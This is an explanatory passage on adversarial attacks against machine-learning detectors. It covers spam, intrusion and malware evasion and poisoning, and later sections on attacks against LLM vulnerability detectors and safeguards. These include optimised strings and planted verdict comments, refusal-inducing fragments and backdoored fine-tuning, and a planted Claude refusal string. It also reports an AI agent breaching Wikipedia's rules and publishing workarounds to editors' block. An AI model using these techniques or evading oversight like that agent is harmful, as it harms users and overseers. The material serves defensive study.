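Muñoz-González and colleagues describe two versions of their poisoning attack, which differ in the attacker's objective. Both use a set of correctly labeled test examples and the model's loss, a number that rises as its predictions get further from the labels. In the error-generic version, which they treat as an availability attack, the attacker looks for poisoned training data that makes the loss as high as possible, to cause as many mistakes as possible. In the error-specific version, the attacker replaces the true labels of the test examples with the desired ones and looks for poisoned training data that makes the loss on those labels as low as possible.

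An error-specific attack can violate either integrity or availability, depending on which labels the attacker changes. To violate integrity, the attacker can leave some labels correct so that the system otherwise works normally. If the attacker changes the labels of many ordinary inputs, legitimate users may no longer be able to rely on the system.

The new term also helps with an ambiguity in the word "targeted". The 80% in the stop-sign experiment is a "targeted-attack success rate", where the target is the label the researchers wanted. In the Berkeley taxonomy, an attack is targeted if the attacker is interested in particular inputs. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, use "error-specific" for the choice of label to avoid this confusion. Xiong and colleagues use "targeted" in a third sense, for an attack aimed at a specific learning algorithm or architecture.

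### When a positive means "admit"

As with the face-recognition door, the usual pairing of errors and attack goals reverses when a positive lets someone in. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2019) also counts a match as a positive, so a false positive wrongly matches two different people. An automatic passport gate opens when the traveller's face matches the photograph on the passport's chip.

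Grother evaluates face recognition at NIST. In slides published by HDIAC (2020), a U.S. defense information centre, he lists border security as the consequence of a false accept at such a gate and inconvenience as the consequence of a false negative. He made the same point about phones to Route Fifty in *How NIST helps facial recognition make better matches* (2018). If a phone fails to recognise its owner, the owner tries again, but a higher rate of false matches makes the phone less secure.

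People who run these systems therefore tend to start from the false positive rate. NIST's *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2017) plots the false match rate against the threshold so that operators can choose a rate that suits their application's security needs. At that rate, the system will still turn away some legitimate users. Grother's slides give an example in which one company's algorithms, held to one false match in a million, rejected 13% of legitimate comparisons in 2017 and 0.6% in 2020.

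The cost rule gives the same decision under either convention. Suppose admitting an impostor is 99 times as bad as delaying a legitimate traveller. If a positive means "same person", the gate should open only when the probability of a match is at least 0.99. If a positive means "impostor", the gate should stay closed when the probability of an impostor is above 0.01. Either way, the gate should open only when the chance of admitting the wrong person is at most 1%.

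A match doesn't always mean "admit". NIST distinguishes searches for people who are expected to be in the database, such as employees entering an office, from searches for people who are not, such as casino visitors checked against a list of compulsive gamblers. In both settings, failing to recognise someone in the database is a false negative. At the casino, this error lets a listed gambler in and defeats the check, while at the office it keeps an employee out and denies service to a legitimate user. The access-based definition in Biggio, Fumera and Roli covers both cases.

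Some errors fit neither integrity nor availability well. Grother told Security Magazine that when investigators search a large database for a face, a false positive puts an incorrect match on a list of candidates for further scrutiny. The person wrongly matched may be neither an attacker nor a user of the system, and may never learn about the search.

### Whether the two attacks are equivalent

Swapping the labels is so easy that the two kinds of attack might seem to be the same. eCampusOntario's *Categories of Attacks*, a chapter from an open textbook, comes close to this view. It pairs each attack with its usual error, then adds that integrity and availability "are equivalent to binary classification". The wording is unclear, but it most naturally means that the two are equivalent when there are only two classes.

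Which error counts as a false negative depends on which class is called positive. Calling harmless messages positive and harmful messages negative turns every false negative into a false positive, and vice versa. A mail filter with a 95% detection rate and a 0.1% false positive rate becomes one with a 99.9% detection rate and a 5% false positive rate. A method for lowering the score of a harmful message becomes, with the signs reversed, a method for raising the score of a harmless one. A theorem about one error therefore has a counterpart for the other, as long as its assumptions still hold after the swap.

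Swapping the labels doesn't change what happens to anyone, though. The same five harmful messages are in the inbox and the same thousand or so harmless ones are in the spam folder. If a miss was 99 times as bad as a false alarm before the swap, a false alarm is 99 times as bad as a miss after it, and the threshold moves from 0.01 to 0.99. The two errors would be interchangeable only if they were also equally bad and the two classes were the same size, but in the mail example there are 9,999 harmless messages for every harmful one.

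The claim that swapping the labels exchanges integrity and availability attacks also depends on the definition of an availability attack. Under the definition used by Biggio and colleagues, an availability attack causes many errors of both kinds. It still causes both after the swap, so it doesn't become an integrity attack. An attack that causes only false negatives becomes one that causes only false positives, which doesn't meet their definition of an availability attack.

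Attackers have more control over some inputs than others. A spammer can reword spam as often as necessary but doesn't write the legitimate email, such as a supplier's quotation. *Asymmetric Certified Robustness via Feature-Convex Neural Networks* (2023) bases a defence on this difference. The paper describes spam filtering as having one "sensitive class", spam, because a spammer tries to make spam look legitimate and "never conversely". It proposes classifiers with a mathematical guarantee, for that class alone, that no change up to a certain size will alter the verdict.

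"Never" fairly describes what a spammer does with a spam message, but it leaves out the merchant who wants a filter to block a competitor's orders. A guarantee that covers only spam would make it harder for the spammer to disguise a message, but would not protect a supplier's quotation from someone who wanted the filter to flag it.

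## Making harmful inputs pass: evasion and targeted poisoning

To get a harmful input past a detector, an attacker can disguise the input or corrupt the detector's training data. Either way, the input must still do its harm once it gets through. If a spammer rewrites a fake bank notice until it reads like a gardening newsletter, it will pass the spam filter but collect no passwords.

### The cheapest disguise

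Evasion is therefore an optimisation problem. The attacker looks for the cheapest change to a harmful input that brings its score below the threshold while the input still does its harm. If x₀ is the original input, x the altered one, g(x) its score and t the threshold, the problem is:

minimise cost(x, x₀), subject to g(x) < t and x still doing its harm

The measure of how much a modification hinders the attacker depends on the kind of input. Biggio and colleagues note that researchers often count the modified words in spam. For a malicious PDF, the measure might be the increase in file size, because larger files take longer to send and so infect fewer computers.

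The problem is easy to solve by hand for a linear filter, which gives each word a weight and adds up the weights of the words in a message. Suppose the fake bank notice scores +3.0, and the filter flags any message that scores 0 or more. The spammer knows some "good words", typical of legitimate mail, that each contribute −0.5. Adding n of them changes the score to 3.0 − 0.5n. Six bring it to exactly 0, which the filter still flags, but a seventh brings it to −0.5, and the notice passes with its link intact.

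The spammer could also disguise a suspicious word. If "verify" contributes +1.5, misspelling it lowers the score as much as adding three good words, so only four good words are then needed. But a spelling mistake in a message supposedly from a bank may make the reader suspicious. Misspelling the word is worthwhile only if it is less of a drawback for the spammer than adding three more words at the bottom of the message.

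The firm can easily catch a message that only just passes by lowering its threshold. If it lowers the threshold from 0 to −1, the filter flags the notice, which scores −0.5. Biggio and colleagues therefore assume a more ambitious attacker, who sets a limit on acceptable changes and lowers the score as far as possible within it. A spammer willing to add 20 good words can reach −7.0. To catch that message, the firm would have to lower its threshold so far that it would probably lose much of its real mail.

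### Finding the good words

The example assumes that the spammer knows the weights, but in practice they may be secret. In *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters* (2005), Lowd and Meek studied two versions of the attack. In a passive attack, the spammer chooses words without feedback from the filter. In an active attack, the spammer sends test messages and sees which get through.

Virus Bulletin's *Does Bayesian poisoning exist?* (2006) reports that in Lowd and Meek's tests, adding random or common words to spam without feedback from the filter was ineffective against naive Bayes, a simple statistical filter that treats each word as separate evidence. Many dictionary words rarely appear in anyone's mail, so the filter doesn't learn to associate them with legitimate messages, and common words appear in spam too. According to Barreno and colleagues, the best words to add are those that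 appear often in legitimate mail and rarely in spam.

Such words are easier to find if the spammer can see the filter's verdicts, for example through an account with the same email provider as the victims. The spammer deletes suspicious words from a test message until the filter passes it, then puts the last one back, so that the message scores only slightly above the threshold. Next, the spammer adds candidate words to this message one at a time. If adding a word makes the filter pass the message, that word must have a negative weight. Testing a thousand candidates takes about a thousand messages, though the test can miss words whose effect is too small to change the verdict.

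Later in 2005, Lowd and Meek's *Adversarial Learning* turned this kind of search into a general mathematical problem. Earlier work had assumed that the attacker knew the classifier perfectly, which Lowd and Meek considered unrealistic. Their attacker learns about the classifier from how it labels inputs, and tries to find an input that it passes and that is close to what the attacker ideally wants to send. This doesn't require reconstructing the whole classifier. They gave efficient algorithms for attacking linear classifiers that use measured quantities and ones that only check whether each feature is present, and demonstrated them on real spam data.

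### Mimicry

Attackers can use a similar disguise against intrusion detectors, called mimicry, by making an attack resemble normal activity. Barreno and colleagues describe several examples, including an attack that Tan and colleagues published in 2002 on a detector called stide. Stide monitors system calls, the requests that a program makes to the operating system, such as opening a file. It treats short runs of consecutive calls as suspicious if it has not recorded them during normal use.

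Suppose a detector checks system calls two at a time, and normal programs have produced the sequences "open, read, close" and "connect, read, write". An attack that produces "open, read, write" contains only the pairs "open, read" and "read, write". Both appear in normal use, so the detector passes the attack. A detector that checked three calls at a time would flag it, because no normal program has made those three calls in that order.

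Tan and colleagues rewrote attacks on two standard Unix programs to achieve the same result with different system calls. In the rewritten attacks, even the shortest unfamiliar sequence of calls was too long to fit in the detector's window. Wagner and Soto independently developed mimicry attacks on another detector, pH, and a method for testing whether a given attack could be disguised this way. Barreno and colleagues conclude that a detector that does well against a known attack can still miss an adapted version, unless it recognizes something essential to the attack.

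Fogla and Lee applied the same idea to network traffic in 2006. Their "polymorphic blending" attacks encrypt malicious traffic so that its statistics match those of normal traffic, and a detector that compares only those statistics cannot distinguish the two.

### Following the gradient

In a linear filter, a word has the same effect on the score in every message. In more complex detectors, the effect of one feature can depend on all the others, so a fixed list of good words is not enough. Biggio and colleagues introduced a more general method in 2013 and explain it in their study of support vector machines. These classifiers place the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest training examples.

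The method uses the gradient, which is the rate at which the score changes with each feature of the input. The attacker takes a small step in the direction that lowers the score fastest, recalculates the gradient and repeats. If a step would exceed the permitted amount of change, the attacker moves the input back to the nearest permitted point. On a linear detector, the gradient never changes, so the attack increases the most effective feature as far as allowed, then moves to the next.

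This search can get stuck among inputs unlike anything in the training data, where the score is of little use to the attacker and no small step improves it. Biggio and colleagues therefore added an optional term that rewards resemblance to known harmless inputs, combining gradient search with mimicry.

An attacker who cannot see inside the detector can train a substitute on similar data, attack the substitute and hope that the same attack works on the real detector. If the attacker can query the real detector, they can use its verdicts to label the substitute's training data.

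### The altered file must still run

A photograph is still a photograph after someone changes a few pixels, so researchers who attack image classifiers usually limit how noticeable the change is. An attacker can change malware much more because the file doesn't have to look convincing, but it still has to open and the malicious code still has to run. Barreno and colleagues point out that some features of an attack, such as the address of the computer it targets, may be hard to fake.

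Spam has to remain readable and require few resources to send. In 2006, spammers began putting their text into images, which text-based filters could not read. Defenders responded with software that extracted the text, and spammers added visual noise to make extraction harder. According to Biggio and colleagues, image spam later declined for reasons that remain debatable. Better detection may have helped, but the images also took more time to generate and more bandwidth to send than plain text.

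The PDF format shows how such a constraint changes the optimisation problem. A PDF file consists of objects, and keywords identify their types. It is difficult to remove an object without corrupting the file, but easy to add one because the format allows new versions to be appended. Biggio and colleagues therefore let their attacker increase a keyword's count but never reduce it.

The researchers tested the attack on 500 malicious and 500 harmless PDF files, which they split randomly into equal training and test sets five times. The detectors counted about 100 keywords. They set the detection threshold for a 0.5% false positive rate and allowed the attacker to add up to 50 keywords. With full knowledge of the detector, the attacker almost always evaded a linear support vector machine after adding 5 to 10 keywords. The most useful additions were found mainly in legitimate files, such as keywords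 for comments and page layout.

A support vector machine with a curved boundary resisted the attack better than a linear one. Keeping the detector secret helped little, since an attacker who worked from a substitute trained on 100 files succeeded only slightly less often. The mimicry term slowed the attack on the linear detector, because the disguised files took a less direct route across the boundary, but it made the attack with full knowledge of the curved detector more successful by keeping the search from getting stuck.

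In this small experiment with one type of feature, a few additions could change a verdict. A detector that also examined the embedded code would have more evidence, and adding comments would not change that code.

### Vulnerability detectors in 2026

The same problem affects tools that use large language models to check source code. Some software teams use such a tool to automatically reject new code that the model classifies as vulnerable, meaning that the code contains a flaw an attacker could exploit. A false negative lets the flaw into the product.

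In *Syntax- and Compilation-Preserving Evasion of LLM Vulnerability Detectors*, Sun, Oprea and Wong (2026) tested six models on 5,000 vulnerable C and C++ functions. They inserted a specially chosen string of characters into places where it should not affect what the program does. The string could replace a variable name or appear in a comment, the name of an unused macro (a text shortcut that the compiler ignores if unused), a disabled block of code or a branch that can never execute.

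The researchers used gradients from one openly available model, Qwen2.5-Coder-14B, to find strings that made it more likely to return the verdict "benign" across ten vulnerable functions. They then used the same strings, unchanged, on all six target models. The table below gives the results, including detection rates after the attack, which are calculated from the study's figures. A vulnerability counts as detected after the attack only if the model still flags it under all five kinds of edit.

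| Model | Detection rate before the attack | Detection rate after the attack | Share of detections lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 31.0% | 0.1% | 99.7% |
| CodeAstra | 69.1% | 3.5% | 95.0% |
| StarCoder2 15B | 99.0% | 12.2% | 87.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder 32B | 22.4% | 0.1% | 99.4% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 6.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 73.6% | 41.2% | 44.0% |

The losses are this high partly because the attacker can try five edits on each function and needs only one to work. The most effective single edit hid 71.6% of the vulnerabilities GPT-4o had detected and 28.1% of those GPT-5-mini had detected. For StarCoder2, the macro hid 86.8%, and no other edit hid more than 4%.

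GPT-5-mini was the most robust, but it wrongly flagged 54% of harmless functions. A model that flags so much might be harder to push towards "benign", but that can't be the whole explanation, because CodeAstra wrongly flagged 70% of harmless functions and still lost 95% of its detections.

Random text of the same length in a comment hid 13.2% of detected vulnerabilities, compared with 91.5% for the optimised string. However, optimisation may not be the easiest attack. In a separate test, the researchers wrote the verdict they wanted into a comment, in the format the model was supposed to use for its answer, and this alone succeeded between 55% and 99% of the time. They treated it as a different weakness because it exploits how the model produces its answer rather than how it analyses the code.

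Access to the target's own gradients can make the attack much stronger. With strings optimised directly on CodeAstra, only 4 of the 3,454 vulnerabilities it had originally detected were still detected under all five edits. Direct optimisation raised the success rate of renaming variables from 4.7% to 85.4%, but lowered that of the disabled block from 42.6% to 16.6%. Sun and colleagues suspect that the search for the disabled block's string got stuck.

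The researchers checked the syntax of all 5,000 altered functions and tried compiling the 1,434 that could be compiled on their own. Renaming broke 9.1% of these, which they counted as failed attacks. They didn't run the programs, so they don't claim to have proved that they behave as before. But comments and unreachable branches never execute, so most of the edits have no obvious way to change a program's behaviour.

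The attack produced false negatives without adding false positives. On a separate set of 500 harmless functions, every function that a model had classified as benign was still classified as benign after the edits.

The models date from 2024 and 2025, so newer ones may do better or worse. The study also leaves out human reviewers and tools that combine language models with conventional code analysis. The optimised strings often look unnatural, so a reviewer or a program that enforces naming rules might notice them.

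Jailbreaks are inputs that get a language model to comply with requests it should refuse. They are the counterpart of evasion attacks on classifiers, but they target the language model itself.

### Irrelevant features in a learned signature

Poisoning the training data can produce the same false negatives as evasion, with less need to disguise the malicious input at deployment time. The "red herring" attack on Polygraph, which Newsome and colleagues published in 2006, does this with training samples that the defender correctly labels as malicious.

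The attack works because one of Polygraph's learning methods produces a signature that requires every feature the malicious samples share. Suppose each sample of a worm contains a feature E, which the worm needs in order to work, and three irrelevant features, A, B and C, which the attacker has added. Polygraph learns the signature "E and A and B and C". The attacker then releases a version without A, which still works but no longer matches the signature.

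If the defender adds the new version to the training data, the learner drops A and requires only E, B and C. The attacker can then leave out B, and later C. With three irrelevant features, the attacker can evade three successive signatures before the signature contains only E, which the worm needs to work. The worm can spread each time defenders collect new samples and retrain.

Careful labeling doesn't prevent this attack, because every label is correct. The learner is vulnerable because it requires all the shared features. Barreno and colleagues note that other learning algorithms don't have this weakness, though Newsome and colleagues found a different attack that makes Polygraph's statistical learner block harmless traffic.

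### Gradual poisoning of an anomaly detector

An anomaly detector learns what normal activity looks like and flags anything too different. If it keeps learning from new activity, an attacker can gradually shift what it treats as normal. Kloft and Laskov worked out how far an attacker can shift the centroid detector, a simple type of anomaly detector.

A centroid detector represents each input as a point and calculates the average, or centre, of its training points. It accepts a new input within distance r of the centre and flags any other. After accepting an input, the detector includes it in the average, which moves the centre slightly.

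Suppose the attacker wants the detector to accept a malicious request outside the sphere. The best strategy is to send a harmless request at the sphere's edge, in the direction of the malicious one. The detector accepts it, and the centre moves towards the malicious request. The attacker repeats this at each new edge until the sphere contains the malicious request.

The number of requests this takes depends on how much the detector remembers. Let n be the number of training points at the start, i the number of points the attacker adds, and D the distance the centre moves, measured in radii. If the detector remembers everything, each new point has less influence than the last, and

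D ≤ ln(1 + i/n)

If the detector keeps only a fixed number n of points in its average, the influence of each new point stays the same. For a detector that makes room by removing a point equal to the current average,

D = i/n

With 1,000 points and a target that requires the centre to move by five radii, the attacker needs at least about 147,000 requests against the detector that keeps all past data, but only 5,000 against the one with a fixed memory. Keeping all past data makes it much harder to move the centre far, but it also prevents the detector from adapting when normal activity changes.

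These formulas assume that the attacker controls all the new traffic. On a real network, ordinary requests keep pulling the centre back. If the attacker controls a share ν of the traffic, an average step pushes the centre forward by ν/n and pulls it back by (1 − ν)D/n. The two effects balance when

D = ν / (1 − ν)

The expected movement never exceeds this value, however long the attack continues. An attacker with 5% of the traffic can move the centre by only about 0.053 radii on average. This result assumes that the detector keeps accepting all ordinary requests. In practice, some fall outside the sphere as it moves, becoming false positives that no longer pull the centre back. Kloft and Laskov therefore considered a detector that stops learning if its false positive rate exceeds a limit. With a limit of 0.5%, the same attacker can move the centre by at most about 0.058 radii.

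They tested the theory on 2,950 ordinary web requests and examples of 20 types of attack. The attacks were close to normal traffic, so the centre had to move by only 0.058 to 0.179 radii for the detector to accept them. Over such short distances, unlimited memory gives little more protection than fixed memory. To move the centre by 0.179 radii, the attacker must add about 18% of the original number of points if the memory is fixed and about 20% if it is unlimited.

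The attacker's share of traffic mattered more. Kloft and Laskov calculated that the attacker needed between 5.5% and 15.2% of traffic, depending on the type of attack. In a simulation of one attack with a calculated minimum of 15.2%, the attacker failed with 14% and succeeded with 16%.

The poisoned requests also have to be valid, a functionality constraint like the one on malware. The ideal point at the edge of the sphere may not correspond to any real request, so the researchers approximated it by joining pieces of ordinary requests. Some of the results were very long, and an operator might notice them. The researchers also assumed that the attacker always knew the detector's current state, reasoning that someone who can observe the same traffic can reconstruct it.

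Whether the required share is realistic depends on how much traffic the site receives. To make up 15.2% of the traffic, an attacker must send about 180 requests for every 1,000 legitimate ones. That would take little effort on a site that receives 1,000 legitimate requests a day, but on a site that receives 100 million, the attacker would have to send about 18 million a day.

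## Making a trained model flag harmless inputs

A rival who wants the building firm's filter to block a supplier's quotation has a harder task than a spammer, because the supplier writes the quotation. The rival has to get something into that message or send something else that causes the filter to block it.

Suppose the filter flags messages that score 5 or more, and the quotation scores 1. A few words typical of spam would add the missing 4 points, but the rival cannot insert them directly. Instead, the rival could pose as a customer and ask the supplier to print a certain "reference line" on all its paperwork. If the line is full of spam words, the supplier will unknowingly get its own messages flagged.

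In some ways, the rival's task is easier than the spammer's. The reference line can be nonsense because it only has to raise the score, whereas disguised spam still has to sell something. Anyone with a spam folder can also guess some words that raise the score, while spammers may need many test messages to find words that lower it.

But the rival doesn't know what else the supplier will write. If the next quotation scores −3, a line worth 4 points is not enough. An attacker who plants text in other people's inputs therefore needs text that works in almost any input.

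### Decoys and forged senders

Attackers can avoid this problem by sending inputs of their own. In 2001, programs called Stick and Snot did this to Snort, an open-source intrusion detector that compares network traffic with a published set of rules. The programs used those rules to generate harmless traffic that set off alarms. People wrote Snort's rules by hand, but the same approach works on a learned detector if the attacker can find harmless inputs that it flags.

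Decoys cause damage through the time staff spend on false alarms and what staff do when there are too many. They don't block anyone else's traffic, because a system that automatically blocks what it flags would stop only the decoys, which the attacker doesn't need.

Barreno and colleagues describe a hypothetical attacker who forges the source of an intrusion so that the system blocks an innocent computer. This doesn't work on every kind of traffic. A sender can put a false address on a packet of data, but any reply goes to the real owner of that address. Web and email connections need an exchange of replies before any content arrives, so they are much harder to forge than one-way traffic.

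A more accurate classifier wouldn't prevent this attack, because the mistake is attributing the traffic to the wrong computer. The defender needs better evidence of where traffic comes from, or a rule that doesn't block all of a computer's traffic because of one packet.

### Harmless programs that resemble malware

An attacker can also publish harmless files that a detector mistakes for harmful ones. Kozák and Jureček tested this with Windows programs in *Effectiveness of Adversarial Benign and Malware Examples in Evasion and Poisoning Attacks* (2025). For a harmless program x that a detector f labels 0, they looked for a change δ such that f(x + δ) = 1. This is the definition of an evasion attack with the labels swapped.

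Researchers adapted seven existing tools for disguising malware so that they make a detector flag harmless files instead. Like the originals, the adapted tools change a file until the detector's verdict changes, but they start with a harmless file rather than a malicious one. Where an original tool inserts pieces of harmless software, the adapted version inserts pieces of malware. Both kinds make their changes in places that should not affect what the program does, such as unused space in the file.

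The harmless programs came from a clean installation of Windows 10. The targets were two detectors that researchers often use, a neural network called MalConv and a model that combines many decision trees. The table shows how often each tool got malware classified as harmless and harmless programs classified as malware.

| Tool and target | Altered harmless programs flagged | Altered malware passed |
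|---|---|---|
| FullDOS against MalConv | 97.6% | 56.0% |
| ExtendDOS against MalConv | 96.8% | 43.5% |
| MAB-Malware against the decision trees | 84.1% | 74.8% |
| PartialDOS against MalConv | 71.9% | 93.1% |
| MAB-Malware against MalConv | 65.0% | 91.0% |
| FGSM against MalConv | 31.0% | 42.2% |
| AMG against the decision trees | 30.3% | 36.1% |
| GAMMA against MalConv | 16.3% | 36.3% |

Three of the eight combinations worked better on harmless programs, and five worked better on malware. The rates exclude files that the tools left unchanged, usually because the detector had already misclassified them.

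The three tools with "DOS" in their names edit the beginning of the file, a section that Windows programs keep only for compatibility with older operating systems. Kozák and Jureček cite work by Demetrio and colleagues, who found that MalConv had learned to base its verdicts partly on this section. Editing it can therefore change the verdict in either direction without changing what the program does on a modern computer.

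Kozák and Jureček tested the altered harmless programs only on the two research detectors. In earlier tests by its developers, MAB-Malware got disguised malware past MalConv 97.7% of the time but past commercial antivirus products only 48.3% of the time. Attempts to get harmless programs flagged might also succeed less often against commercial products.

Kozák and Jureček acknowledge that a harmless file cannot damage the computer it lands on, but they worry that false positives could make users lose trust in antivirus software and lead to costly blocks for legitimate software companies. But if a rival alters a copy of a company's program so that a detector flags it, the company's customers still have the original. The original is at risk only if the detection spreads to it, for example because an antivirus company writes a rule in response that covers both.

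In 2015, Reuters reported that two former employees of Kaspersky, the Russian antivirus company, had accused it of such a scheme. They said Kaspersky had altered copies of common software to look infected and submitted them anonymously to VirusTotal, a service through which antivirus companies share suspicious files. If a rival's detection then became too broad, its product would flag the genuine program on customers' computers. Kaspersky denied ever trying to trick competitors into producing false positives. The alleged scheme resembles poisoning because it relies on rivals updating their detectors in response to the planted files.

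### False matches in image hashing

Some image detectors use perceptual hashing to look for copies of known illegal images. A perceptual hash is a short code computed from an image, and resizing or compressing the image changes the code little or not at all. The detector flags any image whose code matches one on its list. Because the code contains far less information than the image, unrelated images can share a code, and an attacker can alter a harmless image until its code matches a listed one.

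In August 2021, Apple announced a plan to check photographs that users uploaded to iCloud. A neural network called NeuralHash would compute a code for each photograph. Within weeks, outsiders had extracted the network from Apple's software and produced pairs of unrelated images with the same code.

To incriminate an innocent person, the attacker would also have needed the code of a listed image and a way to get the altered pictures into the victim's photo library. A messaging app that saves incoming pictures automatically would have made the second step easier, because the victim's phone would then have uploaded them. Apple planned to act only after about 30 matches and a human check, and it later abandoned the plan.

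### Text that triggers a language model's safeguards

Requests to a language model often contain text that the user didn't type. The user's software may add a prompt template, which is fixed text such as "Answer this maths question step by step". Someone who can change the template can change every request without knowing what the user will ask.

Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2025), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, studied how attackers could exploit a safeguard's false positives to get harmless requests refused. They use "safeguard" to mean either a separate guardrail that screens requests or the tendency to refuse that developers train into the language model itself. Jailbreaks rely on the safeguard's false negatives instead.

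They write m_u for what the user types, m_t for the template and ⊕ for joining the two. The safeguard f returns 1 if it judges a request unsafe and 0 otherwise. An attacker can change the template to g(m_t), or corrupt the model's training so that f becomes f′, or both. For a set M of safe prompts, the attacker ideally wants

f(m_u ⊕ m_t) = 0 and f′(m_u ⊕ g(m_t)) = 1, for every m_u in M

The safeguard accepts all of these requests before the attack and refuses all of them afterwards. If the attacker changes only the template, f′ equals f, and if the attacker only corrupts the training, g(m_t) equals m_t.

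The words "for every" are there because the attacker doesn't control the user's prompt. A jailbreaker can tailor the wording to one request, but this attacker needs a single change that works on requests they haven't seen. Zhang and colleagues measure success as the share of safe test prompts that the safeguard refuses.

The four threat models differ in what the attacker can see and change. A white-box attacker has the safeguard's internal parameters, while a black-box attacker can only send requests and read the answers. Fine-tuning is further training of a finished model on a small set of examples.

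| Threat model | Access the attacker needs | Safe prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| White-box prompt injection | The ability to add text to the victim's requests, and a copy of the safeguard | 97.4% on Llama Guard 3, using only English words |
| Black-box prompt injection | The ability to add text to the victim's requests and to query the safeguard | 85.1% on Llama Guard 3, 52.7% on GPT-3.5, 15.5% on GPT-4o |
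| Poisoned fine-tuning | Control of some fine-tuning data, but no access to the victim's requests | 57.4% on GPT-3.5, 2.3% on GPT-4o |
| Poisoned fine-tuning with a backdoor | Control of some fine-tuning data, and the ability to add text to the victim's requests | 77.8% on GPT-3.5, 12.5% on GPT-4o |

The prompt injection figures in the table are for text placed at the end of each prompt. Llama Guard is a series of openly available guardrail models that classify conversations as safe or unsafe, so an attacker can download a copy.

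The white-box search starts from an openly harmful request, which the guardrail blocks almost wherever it appears. It then changes and removes parts of the text over many rounds, keeping versions that still make the guardrail block most of the sample prompts and favouring those that are short and no longer resemble the original in meaning. It usually ends with a meaningless fragment that contains no request but still triggers the guardrail. Against Llama Guard 3, the new method produced text averaging 40 characters, compared with 179 for an existing method without these preferences.

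Zhang and colleagues tested the fragments on general questions, programming tasks, maths problems, logic puzzles and reading exercises that they had kept out of the search. Fragments made only of English words, averaging 30 characters, caused Llama Guard 3 to block 97.4% of these prompts. The sample published from this setting contains the name of a violent crime, which anyone reading the template could notice, although the researchers describe such text as seemingly safe. When they also banned a list of toxic words, the average length rose to 49 characters and Llama Guard 3 blocked 97.6% of the prompts.

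With no limits on its vocabulary, the attack text caused Llama Guard 3 to block 98.8% of requests when placed at the end of the prompt, compared with 83.5% when placed at random positions. A template usually puts its text in the same place every time, which helps the attacker. The attack also worked better on short prompts than on long ones.

Newer versions of Llama Guard were more vulnerable. Averaged over the seven settings in the study, the attack succeeded 76% of the time against the first version, 90% against the second and 93% against the third. Zhang and colleagues conclude that developers have paid too little attention to induced false positives. That is plausible, but the experiments don't show which change between versions increased the vulnerability.

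Text that works on one safeguard may not work on another. Fragments optimised against Llama Guard 3 made Llama Guard 2, a close relative, block 65.8% of prompts, but made GPT-4o block only 0.7%. Zhang and colleagues hypothesise that GPT-4o's reasoning makes it less sensitive to meaningless text. The black-box attack still made GPT-4o refuse about one safe prompt in six.

Two defences designed to stop jailbreaks, one that randomly alters the request and one that adds protective text, made the attack less successful but badly damaged the guardrails' ordinary performance. The detection rate for harmful prompts fell below 30%, and the false positive rate without any attack rose above 10%.

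### Twenty examples of refusal

In the fine-tuning attacks, the attacker supplies training examples that pair harmless questions with refusals, without changing the training software. After fine-tuning with ten such examples, GPT-3.5 refused 57.4% of safe test prompts, which the attacker did not need to alter.

The backdoor version used 20 examples to teach the model to refuse only when a trigger sentence was present. Some examples paired a harmless question with a normal answer, and others paired a harmless question containing the trigger with a refusal. GPT-3.5 then refused 77.8% of safe prompts that contained the trigger. The study's headline figure of 78% comes from this result, so it depends on the attacker controlling part of the user's prompt as well as the training data.

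Unlike the fragments that the search produces, the trigger can be an ordinary polite instruction, so someone inspecting the template would have no reason to suspect it. But the same few examples had much less effect on the stronger model, GPT-4o, which refused only 12.5% of prompts with the trigger and 2.3% in the version without one. The models in the study date from 2023 and 2024, and newer ones may respond differently.

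### Planted text in deployed services

Until 2026, anyone could make Anthropic's Claude models stop responding without searching for a fragment. Anthropic's developer page *Handle streaming refusals* included a string that triggered a refusal, so that developers could test how their software handled one. After a refusal, the developer had to remove the turn that triggered it from the conversation, or the refusals would continue.

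The string also worked when it came from someone else. Frichette's *Claude Magic String Denial of Service* lists places where an attacker could plant it, including retrieved documents, error logs and group chats. If the software resends the stored conversation with each new request, one planted copy can keep causing refusals until somebody deletes it. According to Frichette, Anthropic had changed this behaviour by May 2026 and the string no longer worked.

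Some people used the string to keep Claude away from their own work. In *Blocking Claude*, Aphyr describes adding it to every page of his blog because he was receiving so much spam written by language models. When he asked Claude about a page, the service paused the chat and showed a message that safety filters had flagged it. He expected the change to take a few days to have full effect, since Claude often used stored copies of pages instead of fetching new ones.

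Wikipedia editors used the string against an AI agent in March 2026. The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist* reports that the agent, built on Claude, had been writing articles in breach of Wikipedia's rules. An editor posted the string, and the agent stopped responding. Another editor tried it about a week later, but it had no effect, apparently because the agent's operator had changed the code. Malwarebytes reports that the agent also published ways around the string on a social network for AI agents.

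In the blog post *The Refusal String Attack* (2026), the agent reports that its session stopped without an error message each time its scheduled program fetched its Wikipedia talk page, and that finding the cause took twelve hours. An AI agent's account of its own breakdown is weak evidence, but the lack of an error message is consistent with Anthropic's documentation, which warned developers that these refusals came without one.

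Unlike in the attack on prompt templates, the string in these cases was supposed to cause a refusal. The filter recognised it correctly, but the page around it was harmless. The people who planted it were not obviously attackers, since the Wikipedia editors were enforcing their site's rules and Aphyr was trying to reduce spam. The same method would have worked just as well on a shared document that a company's assistant needed to read.

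Criminals can also plant such text in their own files. *GuardBreaker* (2026), by the security company ESET, describes a malicious script that a Russia-aligned group used against a target in Ukraine. The script contained a comment asking for help with a nuclear weapon. The comment did nothing when the script ran. ESET believes the comment was meant to make an AI scanner refuse to continue before it reached the malicious code.

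This attacker could easily change the input because it was the attacker's own script. The comment was meant to cause a false positive in the scanner's safeguard, which would treat it as a real request for a weapon, so that the malware would go undetected. The script shows what the group wanted, but ESET does not report that any scanner stopped. Juraj Janosik, who heads ESET's work on artificial intelligence, says in Help Net Security's *Russian hackers plant nuclear weapon prompt in malware* (2026) that companies should not rely on AI analysis alone. For example, a comment would not affect a tool that runs the script in isolation and watches what it does.

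ESET mentions related attempts in malicious software packages. The security company Socket found packages that put text meant to trigger a model's safety policy before the malicious code. Another package repeated a short phrase tens of thousands of times, apparently to reach the limit on how much text a model can process.

### Why an attacker might prefer a refusal

An attacker who can edit files on a victim's computer could usually do something worse than cause refusals, such as steal data or delete the software. Barreno and colleagues wrote in 2010 that attacks of this kind on learning systems were "not common". They similarly suspected that someone who wants to deny service but cannot influence training has better options.

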